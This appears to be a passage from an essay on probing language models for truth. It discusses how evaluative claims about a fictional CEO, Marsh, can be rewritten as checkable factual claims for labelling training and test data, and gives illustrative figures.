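A change in the score for "Marsh is a good CEO" would be harder to interpret. The probe may be measuring approval instead of truth. But the model may also use its approval of Marsh to decide whether she is a good CEO, and then the score should change even if the probe reads the model's verdict accurately. Steering can therefore show whether approval affects scores for factual claims, but it can't show whether basing an evaluation on approval is a mistake. An expressivist would deny that it is.

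### Evaluations rewritten as checkable claims

A researcher who needs ground truth can replace "Marsh is a good CEO" with claims that someone can check. Some of these are about opinions and others about her record:

| Rewritten claim | How to check it | Answer for Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of Marsh's employees approve of her." | Staff survey | False: 30% approve |
| "Shareholders did better under Marsh than at similar companies." | Company accounts | True: 14% a year against 9% |
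| "Fewer employees leave Marsh's company than similar companies." | Personnel records | False: 31% against 15% |
| "With 80% of the weight on returns and 20% on retention, Marsh's overall score is above zero." | Calculation | True: 0.8 |
| "With 70% of the weight on returns and 30% on retention, Marsh's overall score is above zero." | Calculation | False: −1.3 |

These claims could go into a training or test set alongside ordinary facts. They are also more useful to someone who wants to know about Marsh, since a probe that scored them accurately would show what she does well and badly.

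Even so, the researcher has to make some decisions when labelling the sentences. "Similar companies" could mean oven makers or all manufacturers, and a five-year comparison could favour Marsh when a three-year one doesn't. A staff survey records what employees were willing to say on a particular day. Once the researcher has written these choices into the sentence, people who disagree about Marsh can still agree on its label.

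The rewriting leaves out the choice of standard, but a board deciding whether to renew her contract still has to make that choice. The board also has to consider what the claims omit, such as who could replace her and whether the staff losses will eventually reduce the returns.

Another limitation of the attributed claims is that one like "Most employees approve of her" is about the employees, and it can be true even if the CEO is ruining the company. Someone who says it isn't recommending her, as they usually would be if they called her a good CEO.
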